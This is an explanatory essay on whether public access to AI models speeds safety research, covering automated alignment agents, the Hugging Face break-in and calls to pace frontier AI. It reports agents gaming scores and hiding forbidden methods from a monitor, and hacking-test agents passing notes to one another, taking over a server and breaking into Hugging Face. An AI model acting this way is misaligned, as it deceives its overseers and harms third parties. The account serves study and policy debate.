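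In 2024, Abram Demski, who worked on the mathematical and philosophical side of alignment, complained that AI assistants could help with programming but not with technical safety questions. He found that they agreed with whatever he said and repeated his points back to him. He wanted developers to train models on detailed feedback from safety researchers to make them more useful for safety work than for capability development. One reader worried that an assistant might multiply everyone's efforts equally while people put more effort into capabilities than into safety, and Demski shared the worry. Another reader pointed out that many safety researchers spend much of their time on ordinary machine learning and mathematics.

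Two years later, assistants could do some of that ordinary work by themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten faults in other models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each wrote a short paper proposing a training method before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents could read one another's results before trying again. They weren't allowed to copy answers from Claude or any other stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the training method.

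The score is the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that a method closes:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% on a test of honesty has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests, so a method that made large gains on two tests and none on a third scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

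The agents made progress on all ten faults, closing 26% to 96% of the gap according to Anthropic's summary. For every fault, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, to propose methods for seven of the faults, giving each researcher up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average, but Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The agents could see a score and try again, while the people had to submit their ideas untested. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. For three of the faults, no human proposal both scored above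 zero and passed the check on general abilities. The people might have done much better with a chance to revise.

The agents cost about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Running five of them for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the price of the chips. They also didn't seem to need direction, because runs that began with a human researcher's idea did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own.

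In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its safety training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet's best attempt closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Sonnet's result is less impressive than it sounds, because the score came from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet was optimizing for, and it covered only the ten faults.

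Anthropic's blog post on the work is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's own title includes the term "well-characterized", which describes the result better because all ten faults were already well known and had public tests.

### Who needed access

Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 by the time this work appeared in August 2026, but it's unclear whether the experiments began before the release. The timing probably made no difference to Chen and colleagues, because Kirchner works at Anthropic and Chen took part in its fellowship programme, so they could presumably have used the model even if the public couldn't. Outsiders couldn't have run the second experiment, because it needed a version of Opus 4.8 from before Anthropic had finished training it.

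Outsiders can repeat the first one, however. Anthropic published the software, and anyone with a rented chip and an API account, which gives access to the AI that acts as the researcher, can try it on a different fault. They also need an open-weight model to experiment on, because training changes a model's weights, and customers can't change those of a hosted assistant. Chen and colleagues used small versions of Qwen, Llama and similar models.

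A restricted programme could offer outsiders the same assistant, but somebody would have to choose who gets it, and that would often be the laboratory whose models those outsiders want to criticise. A graduate student with no publications might not be accepted, even if she had noticed a fault that nobody else was studying. With wide access she doesn't need anyone's permission. The size of this advantage depends on how much good safety research comes from people in her position, which nobody seems to have measured.

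Outside safety researchers may need access to the strongest models before their public release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos 105 days before the public had anything as good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying alignment in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of the time could barely act as agents or deceive anyone. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he's right, outside researchers can do their most valuable safety work on the newest models, and waiting for public release delays that work.

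The same comparison weakens the case for the early public releases. If the models of 2023 were like bacteria, releasing them gave safety researchers little worth studying.

Amodei wants every frontier company to admit outside evaluators who have nearly the same access as employees and can examine how a model was trained as well as the finished product. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that such evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. They can see things that paying customers can't, but a small team can't follow up as many ideas as thousands of independent researchers.

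### Whether AI can be trusted to check AI

Some alignment researchers hope to hand much more of their work to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents an open research problem: how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. The agents outperformed human researchers. Wen and colleagues say the field has far more promising ideas than people to test them, so cheap agents could remove its main bottleneck.

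*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how automated alignment research could go wrong even if the agents are honest. The agents and their human colleagues could produce a convincing solution for aligning the next system that contains a serious error, then build that system in the belief that it's safe. This would be worse than finding no solution, because they would then at least know they had failed. Much alignment research depends on judgements that are hard to check, and people and agents may miss the same mistakes.

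Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing faults with fixed tests, so nobody had to judge whether an idea only sounded good. They still found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents reran the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to hide a forbidden method from the program that reviewed their plans. None of the methods that the paper reports as successes came from cheating.

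The monitor that looked for the cheating was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, but says this may not be true of future models.

*Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests using AI agents for experimental work first, then using the results to check harder work. For instance, agents could test ways of detecting deceptive alignment. This seems sensible as long as the testing agents aren't deceptive themselves, a possibility also discussed in the essay.

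These doubts apply whether an agent belongs to a laboratory or to one of its customers. But wide access lets more people check the results. If Anthropic's agents find a method that supposedly stops a model from being deceptive, a sceptic at a university can test it on another model, using agents from another company.

### What followed ChatGPT

Ordinary users find faults in AI models, and their complaints can get a fault fixed when testers' doubts have not. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because many users complained that it flattered them and praised their bad ideas. A few of OpenAI's testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company had released the update anyway.

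Public concern about AI also grew after ChatGPT's launch. An open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments appeared within four months, and in July 2023 Amodei testified to the US Senate about the risks. But the letter came soon after the release of GPT-4, which might have alarmed many people even if they had never used ChatGPT.

The effect on laws is also hard to isolate. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The version negotiators agreed on in December 2023 added rules for general-purpose models. California enacted a law on frontier AI safety in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. New York and Illinois (SB 315) have also passed such laws.

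Early public concern is useful if turning it into law takes years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. But a release helps only to the extent that it makes people concerned sooner. If lawmakers would have responded the same way to GPT-4 without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT brought their work forward by at most three and a half months, the time between the two launches.

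Restricted access would have been a poor substitute here, because a few officials can learn what AI does through a private programme, but millions of voters can't form an opinion about it that way.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in that dominated the debate in the summer of 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The company had switched off some safeguards so the test would show the models' full ability. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that most of the activity came from an internal research model it never intended to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

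| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal server |
| Late May | Some agents reached the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed instances of this |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the agents' activity, but they let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server, and shut it down |
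| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of the warning signs. An OpenAI team first noticed agents getting onto the internet about eight weeks before the public disclosure.

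Letting the public use the same models might not have revealed the problem any sooner, because the safeguards in a public product make it harder to discover what a model would do without them. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack computer systems in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it added ChatGPT's usual instructions and the software around the model. With that reduction, a rate of one in a hundred test runs, for example, would fall to less than one in ten thousand. ChatGPT has so many users that one of them might still have seen the behavior, but few people ask a chatbot to break into software.

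An outsider did discover the attack, but that outsider was the target, Hugging Face, which needed no access to OpenAI's models to do so. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face contained the attack, identified the attacker as an autonomous AI agent, and reported it to the police without knowing whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

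Selected researchers then investigated the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. A commenter on the report's LessWrong page thought OpenAI had imposed extremely restrictive terms and then taken credit for allowing an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that America's transport accident investigators have, required by law if necessary.

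METR has asked for more access too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR thinks investigators should answer, such as which safeguards were active, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had taught them to behave this way. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Wide public access can't answer the question about training, because customers never see the training records.

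### Who called for a slowdown

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signers. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they didn't ask for a pause.

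In the passage Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the employees who signed argued that AI could speed up its own development until people no longer understood or controlled it, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They were insiders warning about work inside the laboratories. The break-in may have persuaded more employees to sign, but their argument didn't depend on it.

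Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said the industry might have to slow down so that society could prepare for new capabilities.

On 3 September the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws also responded. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called recent reports of agents cheating on tests and hacking companies a "warning shot". Although they had passed what they considered the three strongest state laws on frontier AI, they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They therefore asked the laboratories to immediately negotiate a common limit on their pace and let outsiders verify it.

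Later that month Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about a slowdown, neither of which came from watching the public use Claude or ChatGPT. Around the summer, AI had begun to speed up its own development drastically, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

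Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind supported Amodei, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and Beijing dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei wrote in his November essay that a White House accord had since encouraged other companies to accept measures similar to embedded evaluators. He now wants laws that require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and that limit how fast AI can improve itself. IFP, an American policy institute, takes up the employees' request and recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways to verify an agreement.

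Public use may have made all this easier. A legislator who has used a coding agent can more easily believe that a group of agents broke into a company. But she couldn't have learned from using one that OpenAI's agents were secretly exchanging messages or that Claude was speeding up research at Anthropic. She depended on insiders, a victim of the attack, and a few investigators with special access for that information.

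Amodei also thinks that selling leading models improves other companies' behaviour. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits and sometimes customers and journalists reward it, which encourages competitors to do the same. He admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that the better behaviour doesn't justify the acceleration if even the best company's practices are inadequate. A company may also not need wide access to attract recruits, since it can attract them with a model it sells only to businesses.

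### Why nobody knows *s* or *a*

In the simple model described earlier, wide access makes safety research *s* times as fast and capability development *a* times as fast. Work by Chen and colleagues suggests that assistants can greatly speed up one kind of safety research, the search for ways to train away faults that already have good tests. But agents could also improve capabilities through the same cycle of proposing a method, training a model and checking the score.

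Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Some serious faults in alignment may appear only after an agent has run for days, so researchers will need long experiments to test a fix.

A large speed-up in one part of safety research can have only a modest effect on the whole. Suppose the search for training methods makes up a third of the work and becomes ten times as fast, while the rest stays the same. Researchers would then finish the whole programme about 1.4 times as fast.

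That is the effect of having assistants at all, but *s* should include only what public access adds. If a tenth of safety research comes from people who would otherwise have no assistant, and an assistant doubles their output, *s* is 1.1. If *a* is 1.06, as in the earlier example of a laboratory that already uses its models privately, researchers complete about 4% more safety work before AI becomes dangerous, while legislators and regulators complete about 6% less of their work. If both kinds of work matter equally, wide access does slightly more harm than good. But if public use also makes legislators and regulators 2% faster, the benefit and harm are about equal.

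All of these numbers are invented, and nobody could detect a 2% change in how fast parliaments respond to AI. Estimating *a* is hard even with a capability index. METR had private data and still couldn't say confidently how much AI had sped up a single company, let alone how much of that speedup depended on sales to the public. Safety research has no comparable index. Tests can measure whether a model flatters people less, but not how close anyone is to controlling a system more capable than its makers.

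A laboratory could measure part of *s* by giving early access to a random half of the safety researchers who apply for it, then comparing what the two groups produce over a year. Experts would still need to judge the work, and they might not agree.
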